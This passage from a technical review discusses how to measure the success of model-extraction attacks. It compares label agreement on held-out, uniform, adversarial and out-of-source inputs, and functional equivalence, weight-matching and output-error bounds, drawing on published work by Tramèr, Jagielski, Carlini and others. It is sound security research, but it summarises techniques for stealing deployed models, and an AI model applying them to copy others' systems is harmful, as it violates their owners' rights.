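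A second victim can help separate these explanations. The evaluator trains it independently for the same task, with the same architecture and training method as the first, and tests both victims on the adversarial examples made for the copy. A higher transfer rate on the first victim would be evidence that the copy has learned something specific to it, provided that the two victims are equally easy to fool by direct attack. Equal rates would give no such evidence. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* reports a similar test in the other direction, which used examples made for the teacher to compare its students with an independent network.

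## How the choice of test inputs changes the agreement

Label agreement depends on the test inputs as well as on the two models. A copy of an image classifier may agree with its victim on more than nine in ten photographs but only six in ten images of random pixels. Each figure is correct for its evaluation distribution, which is how the evaluator draws the inputs.

### Four evaluation distributions

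Most extraction papers test on held-out data, which come from the same source as the victim's training data but were not used to train either model. Keeping the data separate takes care. GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset, has up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, taken from different distances and angles. If the attacker queries the victim with some photographs of a sign and the test set contains others, the copy has in effect been trained on that sign. Juuti and colleagues kept all photographs of a sign in the same set, and they point out that Papernot and colleagues, whose attack they re-ran, did not.

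An evaluator can generate uniform random inputs without any data by drawing each feature independently, with every permitted value equally likely. For a census model, this produces a person with a random age, occupation and number of working hours. For an image classifier, it produces an image of random pixels. Uniform agreement is the share of these inputs on which the two models give the same label.

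Natural data from elsewhere are real inputs from a source other than the victim's, such as photographs from a different camera or emails from a different company.

A paper that measures agreement on adversarial inputs has to state which model the evaluator used to make them. Examples made using the victim are the same for every copy, so they allow a fair comparison between copies, but an attacker without the victim's weights can't easily make them. An attacker would instead use examples made using the copy, but then each copy has its own test set.

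### What agreement on one distribution implies for another

Let P and Q be two evaluation distributions, and let S be the set of all inputs on which the copy and the victim give the same label. Agreement on P is the probability that an input drawn from P falls in S, and agreement on Q is the same probability for Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. Since S is one such set:

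|agreement on P − agreement on Q| ≤ TV(P, Q)

This limit is useful when the distributions are close. The invented road-sign copy matches its victim on every speed limit sign, half of the stop signs and a quarter of the yield signs, so agreement was 94% on a mix of 90% speed limits, 6% stop signs and 4% yield signs. In a town with twice the share of stop and yield signs, the mix is 80%, 12% and 8%. If the photographs of each kind of sign are otherwise alike, the total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.1, so agreement in the town must be at least 84%, and the actual figure is 88%.

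Comparing how likely each input is under P and Q gives a tighter limit in this example. If no input is more than c times as likely under Q as under P, the models disagree on Q at most c times as often as on P. Here c is 2, so disagreement can rise from 6% to at most 12%, and it reaches that limit.

The total variation distance between photographs and random pixels is close to 1, so the limit is useless. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, most of them pure black, while a random picture of the same size with 256 equally likely shades has only about three pure black pixels. The set of pictures with more than 100 pure black pixels therefore has a probability near 1 under the digit distribution and near 0 under the random one. A copy that agrees with its victim on 99% of digits could have almost any level of agreement on random pixels, and the reverse is also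 true.

No limit that ignores how the models work can be tighter, because a copy could in principle match the victim everywhere inside S and contradict it everywhere outside. Trained models don't behave in such an extreme way, and agreement on one distribution may well rise with agreement on another. Only experiments can show how closely the two are linked, and the results vary widely between kinds of model.

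### Retraining a clothing classifier

Jagielski and colleagues measured agreement on three distributions of test inputs in an experiment on how much of a copy's behaviour comes from chance. The victim classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of ten kinds of clothing. The attacker was unusually strong because it had the victim's training images and knew exactly how the victim was trained. The researchers labelled the images by querying the victim, trained copies on those labels, and repeated each run ten times.

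The two main sources of randomness in training are the network's starting weights and the order in which the training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes the images. A number called a seed determines each. The researchers gave the copies the victim's seeds for both, only one, or neither. Even with both seeds fixed, graphics processors introduce tiny differences between runs.

The researchers made the adversarial inputs by altering test pictures with FGSM, using the victim's weights and changing each pixel by at most 25/255 (about a tenth) of its range.

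| Seeds shared with the victim | Test data | Adversarial inputs | Uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and image order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Image order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Sharing both seeds raises agreement by only 0.3 points on test data, but by 6.5 points on adversarial inputs and 5.5 on uniform ones, so an evaluator who had only the test data would conclude that the seeds hardly matter. Sharing only one seed doesn't raise agreement on any of the three.

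Agreement on the adversarial images is low partly because FGSM moves images towards or across the victim's decision boundary, where a small shift in the copy's boundary changes the copy's label. These figures do not measure how well an attacker's own adversarial examples would work, because the attacker would generate those from the copy.

A learned copy is one that an attacker trains on the victim's answers instead of solving for the weights. If two such copies trained on the same answers label an input differently, chance in the training determined at least one of the labels. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that this randomness prevents even an attacker with the victim's exact training set from exceeding about 93.4% agreement on test data.

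This ceiling depends on which models they compared. Their text describes agreement among the ten copies, while the table's caption suggests agreement between the copies and the victim. If the figures are for agreement among the copies, the ceiling is higher, because whenever two copies give different labels, at least one of them must differ from the victim. Copies that disagree with one another on 6.6% of inputs therefore disagree with the victim on at least 3.3%, on average. With no shared seeds, this would limit average agreement with the victim to about 97% on test data, 84% on adversarial inputs and 80% on uniform inputs.

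The ceiling also depends on the training method. In preliminary experiments on Fashion-MNIST, the same researchers raised agreement from 95% to 96.5% with gradient matching, which trains the copy to reproduce how the victim's output changes as the input changes. This requires more access than ordinary queries provide, but even the starting 95% is above 93.4%. The experiment is good evidence that chance in training limits how closely a learned copy can match its victim, and that the limit is much lower away from the test data, but it is weaker evidence for any particular value of that limit.

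Agreement can also vary between test sets from the same source. Jagielski and colleagues found that copies matched the original model most easily on the most prototypical pictures, those that best represent their class. A test set of plain T-shirts and ordinary trousers would therefore show higher agreement than one full of unusual garments.

### Uniform agreement in small and large networks

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues reported agreement on held-out data and on 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random. One model they attacked was a neural network that sorted census records into five racial categories. It had a single hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown weights. The attacker sent random queries, received probabilities, and searched for weights that would reproduce them.

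| Queries | Agreement on test data | Uniform agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

With 1,112 queries, the copy disagrees with the victim three times as often on uniform inputs as on held-out census records. With 11,125 queries, it disagrees on 0.01% of the 10,000 uniform inputs, which is one input, and on 0.04% of the census records, which is about six records. The two rates converge because the copy is approaching functional equivalence, so the choice of test inputs matters most for imperfect copies.

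The same pattern appeared when victims returned only labels. Copies of the small networks reached 99.16% agreement on test data and 98.24% on uniform inputs, after an average of 108,200 queries per victim. For multiclass logistic regressions, all three ways of choosing queries that the researchers tried gave lower error on test data than on uniform inputs. Even copies trained entirely on uniform inputs matched the victim better on real records. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that real records lie further from the decision boundaries on average, because the victims separate the classes by wide margins. A copy whose boundary is slightly out of place will still label such records correctly.

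When Juuti and colleagues tried one of the 2016 attacks on larger image classifiers, they found that uniform agreement is not always stricter than test agreement. Their MNIST network had 486,011 parameters, and the attacker sent 102,400 queries. That is about one query for every five parameters, compared with five queries per parameter in the last row of the table above. None of the queries was a real digit; a quarter were random images, and the rest came from a search for points near the copy's decision boundary.

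Of the attacks they compared on MNIST, this one produced the highest uniform agreement, but the copy's agreement with its victim on real digits was only 6.3%. The attack by Papernot and colleagues, which starts from a hundred real digits, reached 95.1% with the same number of queries. On GTSRB, the 2016 attack reached 0.2%. Targeted transfer was also very low, at 1.1% on MNIST and 2.1% on GTSRB.

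These test figures are again macro-averaged F-scores. A copy that answered "8" to every digit would have a macro F-score of 1.8%, but would agree with an accurate victim on about 10% of the digits. Guessing at random among the ten digits would score about 10% by either measure. The 0.2% on GTSRB is about what a copy would score if it gave every picture the same label and the victim gave that label to one picture in twenty. By either measure, these copies had learned almost nothing about how their victims classify real images.

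One possible explanation is that many image classifiers give most random images the same label. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that failed to copy deeper networks with noise because a single class dominated the victim's answers. If a victim labels 90% of random images "8", a copy that always answers "8" has 90% uniform agreement but is useless on digits. The problem doesn't affect every network or every kind of noise, since the paper also cites a study that accurately copied a four-layer digit classifier using images whose pixels were randomly on or off.

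A dominant class would also change how to read the 60.2% uniform agreement on Fashion-MNIST. That figure is high compared with the 10% expected by chance when ten labels are equally common. But if one label made up three quarters of each model's answers on random images, the two models would agree on at least 56% of the images even if their answers were otherwise unrelated. Judging a uniform agreement figure therefore requires knowing how often each model gives each label on those inputs, which Jagielski and colleagues do not report.

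By contrast, uniform agreement began at about 10% for the attacks that started from real digits. It rose as the attacker added synthetic queries and stopped rising at about 6,400 queries. Yet the copies eventually matched the victim on nearly all real digits. For image classifiers, low uniform agreement shows that a copy isn't functionally equivalent to its victim, but it gives little information about whether the copy would be useful on photographs.

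### Decision trees and the branches that data miss

The case for uniform inputs is stronger for decision trees. A decision tree sorts a record by a series of checks on its features, such as whether the applicant's income is above £30,000. Each path through the checks ends at a leaf, which gives the label. Each leaf therefore covers a box-shaped region of the input space, and a test set may have no records in some of these boxes.

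Suppose a bank's decision tree rejects applicants under 21 who earn more than £200,000, and a copy accepts them. If the test data includes no such applicants, the copy may agree with the tree on every test input. If the evaluator instead draws ages uniformly from 18 to 98 and incomes uniformly up to £1 million, about 3% of the applicants fall in this leaf, and the test reveals the error. Oksuz and colleagues prefer uniform inputs for this reason when researchers claim to have recovered a tree's whole function.

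Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) extract models using counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would change the model's answer. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, they measured agreement on test data and on 3,000 inputs sampled uniformly from the input space. They put more weight on the uniform sample because it reflects how well the copy matches the victim over the whole input space, but they found the same trends with both measures.

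Their appendix reports both test and uniform agreement for random forests, which combine the answers of many trees. The forests used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Two older attacks, each tested with two ways of generating explanations, had 3,000 queries per forest. In three of the four combinations, both measures rounded to 1.00 for every forest. In the fourth, uniform agreement was 0.99 or 1.00 and test agreement was 0.98 or 0.99, so the copies did slightly worse on the real data, by about two points at most.

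This counts against the idea that test data usually hide large errors in tree copies, but COMPAS is an easy case. Its records have only five features, three with two possible values and two with a limited set of ordered values, so about a thousand test records can cover much of the input space. The copies were also nearly perfect, and such copies will score well on almost any distribution. Khouna and colleagues' own attack recovered the same forests exactly with fewer than 150 queries on average, so the 3,000 queries allowed for the other attacks were generous.

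Agreement differs more between the two input distributions for imperfect copies of larger trees. Tramèr and colleagues attacked eight public trees from BigML, identifying each leaf by the label and confidence that the service returned. When several leaves had the same label and confidence, the attack could mistake them for one leaf and miss the test that separated them. In the basic version of the attack, four of the eight copies agreed perfectly with the originals on both distributions. The table shows the other four.

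| Tree | Leaves | Distinct leaf identifiers | Agreement on test data | Uniform agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 92.45% | 86.40% |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 99.98% | 99.61% |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 99.13% | 99.90% |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 87.20% | 100.00% |

The Steak Survey copy fits the argument for uniform inputs, because the attack reached only a fraction of the tree's leaves and the error is larger on uniform inputs than on real records. The Email Spam copy shows the opposite pattern, with an error of zero to two decimal places on uniform inputs but disagreement with the victim on about one real email in eight.

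A likely reason is that real emails are concentrated in a small part of the input space. Suppose an email reaches a certain leaf only if each of ten features is in the lowest twentieth of its range. A uniform input has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of reaching that leaf. But if the features count particular words, many ordinary emails will reach it because they contain none of those words. Uniform sampling can therefore miss the branches that real data use most, though test data can miss other branches.

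A better version of the attack, which left some features blank in its queries, raised test agreement on the spam tree from 87.20% to 99.70%. Uniform agreement did not reflect this improvement because it was 100.00% for both versions.

Uniform agreement also depends on the range and scale the evaluator chooses for each feature. If the evaluator draws incomes uniformly between £0 and £1 million, a leaf for incomes below £30,000 covers 3% of the range. If the evaluator draws the logarithm of income uniformly, from £1,000 to £1 million, the same leaf covers 49%. A copy that is wrong throughout that leaf would lose 3 percentage points of agreement in the first case and 49 in the second. Two papers can therefore report very different "uniform agreement" for the same tree and copy.

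Uniform inputs suit tabular models better than image models, mainly because a random record may describe a possible person, whereas a random image never looks like a plausible photograph. With only a few features, random and real records also overlap enough that agreement on one gives some indication of agreement on the other. This advantage shrinks as the number of features grows, and the spam tree's 46 features were already enough for the two agreement rates to differ.

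### Text and natural data from elsewhere

Text has no obvious uniform distribution, so the evaluator has to choose a vocabulary, a length and how often each word should appear. Krishna and colleagues drew words with equal probability for two of their tasks, but for question answering they drew them according to their frequency in Wikipedia. They then made each question from words in the passage, starting with a question word such as "what" and ending with a question mark.

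Their victims were versions of BERT, a language model Google had trained on a large body of text and released publicly. The researchers adapted it to several tasks, including SQuAD, in which the model answers a question by picking out words from a passage. The attacker had no SQuAD data. The attacker trained two copies on the victim's answers to made-up questions, one using real Wikipedia passages and the other using passages of random words.

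Krishna and colleagues measured agreement on SQuAD with an F-score for the word overlap between the two models' answers. They tested each copy on SQuAD's development data, which consist of real questions and passages, and on new queries of the kind the copy had trained on. In a separate experiment, they trained five victims that differed only in random seed and measured the average agreement between pairs.

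| Test inputs | Copy trained on Wikipedia passages | Copy trained on random words | Pairs of victims with different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 86.6 | 78.1 | 90.4 |
| Wikipedia passages, made-up questions | 59.2 | – | 53.0 |
| Random words, made-up questions | – | 50.5 | 41.2 |

Both copies agreed with the victim far more on real questions, which they had never seen, than on made-up questions like those they trained on, even though a model usually does best on the kind of data it trained on. Krishna and colleagues rightly take the low figures on made-up questions as a sign that the copies are far from functionally equivalent to the victim. But the last column shows that those figures don't mean the copies learned little about the victim's behaviour on such inputs.

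The pairs of victims provide a baseline because neither model learned from the other's answers. On real questions, the Wikipedia copy agrees with its victim 3.8 points less than another victim would, and the random-word copy 12.3 points less. On made-up questions, the Wikipedia copy agrees 6.2 points more than another victim would, and the random-word copy 9.3 points more. By this comparison, the copies had learned more of their victim's specific behavior on made-up questions, where their raw agreement was lowest. The comparison covers only one task, and it is rough because the two experiments may have used different samples of made-up questions.

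The five victims also show that many of a victim's answers to strange inputs result from chance during training. The victims scored almost the same on real questions, with F-scores between 90 and 90.5, yet their answers to random words had an average overlap of only 41.2. Krishna and colleagues then sorted a large pool of made-up queries by how well different victims agreed on them. Copies trained on the queries with the highest agreement did much better on real questions than copies trained on those with the lowest, especially when the attacker used few queries. This suggests that answers that victims disagree on contain less information about the task.

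The five victims agreed more closely on their own training questions (96.9) than on the development questions (90.4). Testing a copy on inputs that both models trained on may therefore overstate how closely they agree elsewhere, which is a reason to keep the victim's training data out of the test set.

The Wikipedia test uses real passages but artificial questions, so the fall in agreement from 86.6 to 59.2 cannot be attributed to the change of source alone. A better test would use real questions about real passages from another field, such as medicine or law. The evaluator should also compare two independently trained victims on the same questions. If they agree on only 70% of the medical questions, a copy that agrees with its victim on 70% matches it as closely as another independently trained victim would.

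### Whether one distribution should be standard

The main argument for a standard distribution is that without one, researchers can choose the test inputs that make their attack look best. A paper that gave only uniform agreement for the 2016 attack on MNIST could have presented a useless copy as the best of those tested. Held-out test data are the obvious candidate for a standard. Many datasets come with a fixed test set, so the evaluator does not have to choose a range for each feature or a limit on adversarial changes. Test data also resemble the inputs the victim was built to handle.

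Uniform inputs also have some advantages as a standard. Anyone who knows the permitted range of each feature can generate any number of them without access to the victim's data. In a large input space, they are also very unlikely to repeat the attacker's training inputs. But they are not enough on their own, because for both MNIST and the spam tree, the extracted model scored high on uniform inputs but agreed poorly with the victim on real ones.

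Using only test data would also hide differences that matter to someone who intends to use the copy on unusual inputs. On Fashion-MNIST, copies that shared both of the victim's seeds scored almost the same on test data as copies that shared neither, but scored 6.5 points higher on adversarial inputs. The Steak Survey copy was nearly twice as likely to be wrong on a uniform input as on a real record.

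It is better for every paper to report agreement on held-out test data and also on the input distribution that matches the copy's purpose. The common test set makes it harder for researchers to choose favourable inputs, and the second measurement tests the claim they are making.

| Purpose of the copy | Inputs to test, besides held-out data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the victim's service | Natural data from the thief's own source | The thief's customers may differ from the victim's |
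| Preparing adversarial examples | Adversarial inputs made on the copy | The attacker will send these to the victim |
| Membership inference | Natural data that include outliers | The records of interest may be unusual |
| Reproducing a tree or other tabular model in full | Uniform inputs, with the range and scale of each feature | Real records may never reach some branches |
| Reproducing an image classifier in full | Uniform inputs and adversarial inputs made on the victim | Errors may appear only away from real photographs or near the victim's boundaries |

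For the last two purposes, the additional tests can disprove the claim but not prove it. A single input on which the labels differ shows that the copy is not equivalent to its victim, whichever distribution the input came from. Perfect agreement on a sample is much weaker evidence, since even 3,000 uniformly drawn inputs would usually miss a leaf that covers a ten-thousandth of the input space.

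## Equality on all inputs and distance between weights

Testing cannot prove that a copy is functionally equivalent to its victim, because there are too many possible inputs. For example, there are about 10^1,888 possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. An evaluator can instead bound how often the models differ, compare their weights, or accept equality within a tolerance.

### What a clean sample can support

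Suppose the evaluator draws n inputs independently from some distribution and the two models agree on all of them. If the true disagreement rate is r, the probability of such a clean sample is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a copy matches the original model on all n randomly sampled inputs, the 95% confidence bound on its disagreement rate is about 3/n, the rate at which the probability of seeing no disagreements falls to 5%. Ten thousand matches therefore bound the rate at about 0.03%, and 3,000 bound it at about 0.1%. The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the inputs, and only if the attacker did not use those inputs to build the copy.

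Real disagreements can be much rarer than that. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero unless k chosen features all fall within narrow ranges. For each feature, three ReLU neurons combine into a bump, which is zero outside the range and peaks in the middle. A further ReLU adds up the bumps and subtracts k − 1. If each bump has a height of 1, the result is positive only when all k features are in range. (The printed formula gives the bumps a height of one half, which for two or more features would make the network zero everywhere. Doubling them fixes this.)

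With 256 shades per pixel and k = 3, such a network responds to only one of the 256³ (about 16.8 million) combinations of three pixel values. A copy that always outputs zero is wrong only on that combination. A test on 10,000 uniformly random pictures would have a 99.94% chance of missing the difference. The evaluator would need about 50 million pictures to have a 95% chance of finding it.

An attacker without the weights has the same problem, since a query that returns zero rules out only one of the places where the nonzero response could be. Jagielski and colleagues show that extraction takes on the order of pᵏ queries in the worst case, where k is the number of chosen features and p is the number of values each can take. With ten chosen pixels of 256 values each, that is about 10²⁴ queries.

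These networks are artificial, and there is no particular reason to expect an ordinary digit classifier to behave like one. But a sample with no disagreements cannot rule it out, so a bound on the disagreement rate tighter than 3/n requires either an assumption about the victim model or access to its weights.

### Checking equality from the weights

Even access to both models' weights may not be enough to settle the question. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general. A method that solved every case efficiently would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. One of these is subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. The proof turns any such problem into a pair of networks:

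1. Each input feature is 0 or 1 and indicates whether the corresponding number is in the subset.
2. The first network uses the numbers as weights, so it computes the sum of the subset. Three ReLU neurons then make its output non-zero only if the sum equals the target.
3. The second network always outputs zero.
4. The two networks are therefore equivalent exactly when no subset adds up to the target.

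If the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 12, the networks differ on the input that selects 3 and 9, which add up to 12. If the target is 11, the networks are equivalent because no selection adds up to 11. Three numbers give only eight inputs to check, but 60 numbers give more than 10¹⁸.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and it may be easy to tell that two networks are equivalent if, for example, they have the same weights in a different order. But rounding errors keep real attacks from recovering weights exactly, so their success usually depends on how close the copy is to the original.

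### Maximum output error

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov measured closeness in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* with the (ε, δ) definition, which lets the outputs differ by more than ε on at most a share δ of a set of inputs S:

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S

The smallest ε that works with δ = 0 is the maximum output error.

For δ = 10⁻⁹, the researchers ran both models on a billion inputs and reported the largest difference. By the argument above, a billion draws support a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence, but a δ of 10⁻⁹ with only 63% confidence.

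The choice of S can matter more. In the paper's introduction, S is the set of inputs with every feature between 0 and 1. In the results section, it is a ball whose radius equals the number of features. With 784 pixels, points in the first set are at most 28 from the origin, while points in the ball can be as far as 784. An error in a weight changes the output more when the inputs are larger, so the same copy could have very different values of ε on the two sets.

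Sampling cannot establish the maximum output error, and even approximating it is NP-hard, so the researchers compute upper bounds. One method follows the error through the network layer by layer. Suppose a layer of the victim receives the vector h, and the same layer of the copy receives a vector at distance e from h. Let A be the victim's weight matrix, Ã the copy's, and β the difference between their biases. Then:

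error after the layer ≤ ‖Ã‖ · e + ‖Ã − A‖ · ‖h‖ + ‖β‖

The norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. The first term of the bound is error from earlier layers, and the other two come from this layer's weights and biases. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so the bound carries over to the next layer. The formula printed in the paper is shorter and cannot be right, because if the biases matched, it would give zero error after the first layer however much the weights differed. The published bounds are therefore reliable only if the code used a complete version of the formula.

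The second method expresses both networks as linear constraints, with a binary variable for each ReLU, and uses a solver to search for the largest difference between their outputs. The result is accurate to about 10⁻¹⁰, but the running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method works only for small networks.

### Matching the weights before measuring

Parameter distance makes sense only after the evaluator has matched the two sets of weights. The functions 2·ReLU(3x) and 6·ReLU(x) are identical, but their weights, (3, 2) and (1, 6), are 4.47 apart in Euclidean distance. Changing the 2 in the first function to 2.1 moves its weights by 0.1 but changes every non-zero output by 5%. Without matching, the distance would rank a perfect copy far below an imperfect one.

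Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov first pair each neuron in the copy with one in the same layer of the victim. They then multiply the copied neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, chosen to fit them to the victim's, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In the example, a factor of 3 turns the copy's weights from (1, 6) into (3, 2), and the distance becomes zero.

The choice of scale still affects the distance for imperfect copies. The weights of 2·ReLU(3x) and 2.1·ReLU(3x) are 0.1 apart. If the evaluator first rescales both networks so that the incoming weight is 1, the weights become (1, 6) and (1, 6.3), which are 0.3 apart. Jagielski and colleagues rescale each neuron so that one incoming weight is 1, whereas *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) gives each neuron's incoming weights a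 Euclidean length of 1.

Matching can also fail. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found pairs of networks whose outputs differed by at most 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but a billionth of inputs, but whose weights they could not align. They suspect that networks can be equivalent in more ways than reordering and rescaling. A large distance after matching may therefore mean only that the matching failed, although a small distance still shows, by the layer-by-layer bound, that the two functions are close.

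Once the weights are matched, papers summarise the differences in several ways. The table applies four of them to an invented copy with 10,000 weights. One weight is wrong by 0.3, and each of the others by 2⁻²³, or about 0.0000001.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Mean of the absolute differences | 0.00003 |
| Root mean square (RMS) error | Square root of the mean squared difference | 0.003 |
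| Maximum error | Largest absolute difference | 0.3 |
| Average bits of precision | Mean of −log₂ of the absolute differences | 23.0 |

The bad weight lowers the average precision by only 0.002 bits, but it alone determines the maximum error. Some papers also divide each difference by the size of the weight to get a relative error.

### One wrong weight in a two-layer network

The invented copy resembles the results Jagielski and colleagues got when they recovered the weights of networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, their attack recovered the first weight matrix to an average precision of 23 bits. For a network similar in size to one in earlier work, they report an average error of 0.0000009, whereas an error of 2⁻²³ would be about an eighth of that. A few large errors could explain the difference, because they raise the average error much more than they lower the average number of bits.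 The two figures may also come from different networks.

The earlier work, by Batina and colleagues, used electromagnetic measurements of a chip running the model and reached an average error of 0.0025, more than two thousand times larger. They reported the copy's test accuracy but not its agreement with the victim, so the two copies' behaviour cannot be compared in the same way.

Label agreement on the 10,000 MNIST test images was 100% for networks of up to 50,000 parameters and 99.98% (all but two images) at 100,000. On CIFAR-10, agreement was 100% for networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters, so each copy repeated all of its victim's errors on the test set. This is unusually strong evidence because these victims were poor classifiers. The smallest was right on only 29.2% of images, and an equally accurate model with independent errors would agree with it on about 14%.

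Copies of larger networks were less exact, and Jagielski and colleagues traced the problem to errors in single weights. About one in 10,000 of the attack's measurements fails and leaves one weight clearly wrong. The wrong weight alone would do little harm, especially if it belongs to a pixel that is black in most pictures. But the attack then uses that weight to calculate the neuron's bias, from an input at which the neuron's weighted sum plus bias should be zero. If the weight is off by 0.3 and the pixel's value at that input is 2, the bias will be off by 0.6. Unlike the weight, the bias affects the neuron on every input, including those where the pixel is black.

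In the worst case described, a copy with 128 hidden neurons agreed with its victim on 80% of inputs. Training the copy's biases and second layer raised agreement to 99.75%. An MNIST network of this size has about 100,000 parameters, but the 80% copy cannot be one of the five averaged to get 99.98%, because including it would have made the average 96% at most.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* evaluates this attack again, along with another earlier attack by Rolnick and Kording, and reports maximum errors instead of averages. Each network's name lists its layer sizes, so 784-32-1 has 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and one output. The table converts the published powers of two.

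| Network | Attack | Maximum weight error | Output error on all but a billionth of inputs | Bound on maximum output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 0.31 | 9.2 | 23 |
| 784-32-1 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 0.29 | 28 | 34 |
| 784-128-1 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
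| 10-10-10-1 | Rolnick and Kording | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.09 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The networks in the first and third rows are about as large as those on which the same attack had reached 100% and 99.98% label agreement. They have one output instead of ten, and S contains many inputs that look nothing like digits, but the contrast is still striking. An attack whose average precision was 23 bits left some weights wrong by about 0.3, and the output errors were correspondingly large. An output error of 23 is hard to interpret without knowing the usual size of the outputs, but the newer attack's errors on the same architecture are billions of times smaller.

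The values in the last two columns can also differ widely. For the 40-20-10-10-1 network, the bound on the maximum error is about 300 times the error found on a billion samples. Either the sample missed the worst inputs or the bound is loose, and the two figures aren't enough to tell which.

### Deeper networks

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) claims to recover all the parameters of a ReLU network "with arbitrarily high precision". Its main demonstration is on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that the experiments assumed the attacker had already recovered the absolute values of the weights with the 2020 method, which in practice failed beyond the third layer.

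The attack still had to find one sign per neuron. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that an attacker's measurements give the ratios between a neuron's weights but not their scale. The next layer can compensate for a positive scale factor, but a negative one switches the neuron on for inputs where it should be off. The demonstration network has 2,048 hidden neurons, so the experiment tested the recovery of about 2,000 signs rather than 1.2 million weights.

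Liu and colleagues attacked narrower networks with eight hidden layers and introduced a measure called coverage. They call a weight effective if it can influence the output for at least one input in the region under study, which requires both neurons it connects to be active at once. Coverage is the share of inputs in the region for which no missing weight can influence the output. The evaluator estimates it by running random inputs through the network and counting those that depend on a missing weight.

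| Victim | Effective weights recovered | Effective weights missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 neurons per hidden layer | 99.91% | 23 | 91.75% |
| MNIST, 8 neurons per hidden layer | 99.71% | 19 | 74.12% |
| MNIST, 16 neurons per hidden layer | 99.82% | 25 | 71.35% |

On the smaller MNIST network, 19 missing weights affect the output on more than a quarter of the inputs. The larger one has a higher share of its weights recovered but lower coverage. The share of weights recovered also overstates the attack's success because most weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to attack. In the smaller MNIST network, that layer has 6,272 of the 6,728 weights. The recovered share can be much lower in deeper layers, such as 89.74% in the fifth layer of the CIFAR-10 network. All of these figures assume that the attacker has already recovered the preceding layers perfectly.

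For complete attacks, without that assumption, Liu and colleagues report an output error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. Three differences keep this from being comparable with the 2020 results:

- The error is relative to the victim's output. If the victim outputs 0.001 and the copy 0.002, the absolute error is only 0.001 but the relative error is 100%.
- The result leaves out 27% of inputs, instead of a billionth.
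- The inputs come from a box that extends 1,000 in each direction from the origin, which keeps most neurons switching on and off. Real digits fill a tiny part of this box, so the copy could do better or worse on them than 73% suggests.

Coverage helps distinguish rounding errors from errors caused by missing weights. Better arithmetic should reduce rounding errors, but recovering a missing weight requires more information from the victim. Liu and colleagues found that the output error dropped sharply once they excluded about as many inputs as the missing weights affected, so most of the large errors were due to missing weights.

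### Victims that return only labels

Labels reveal less about the weights than raw outputs do. A classifier's labels stay the same when all its logits are multiplied by the same positive number or when the same function of the input is added to every logit. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* therefore extends the (ε, δ) definition by allowing a fixed positive scale factor between the outputs of the two models. Without that factor, a copy with the original's exact decision boundary could have an arbitrarily large output error.

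Ito and colleagues drop the output error and call two classifiers ε-functionally equivalent on a stated distribution if their labels match with probability at least 1 − ε. In the 2020 definition, ε was the size of an output error, but here it is the share of inputs on which the labels may differ. "Functionally equivalent" can therefore describe a copy accurate to eight decimal places on all but a billionth of inputs, or one whose label differs from the original's on one input in fifty.

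Their copies are closer to the second description. The victims had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained to classify MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing. Using labels alone, the attack recovered all neurons except those that were never or almost never active, and every copy gave the same label as its victim on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs. That many inputs makes sampling error negligible, but they were Gaussian noise, not digits or clothes. On noise, the victim may give one label to most inputs, as can happen with uniformly random pixels.

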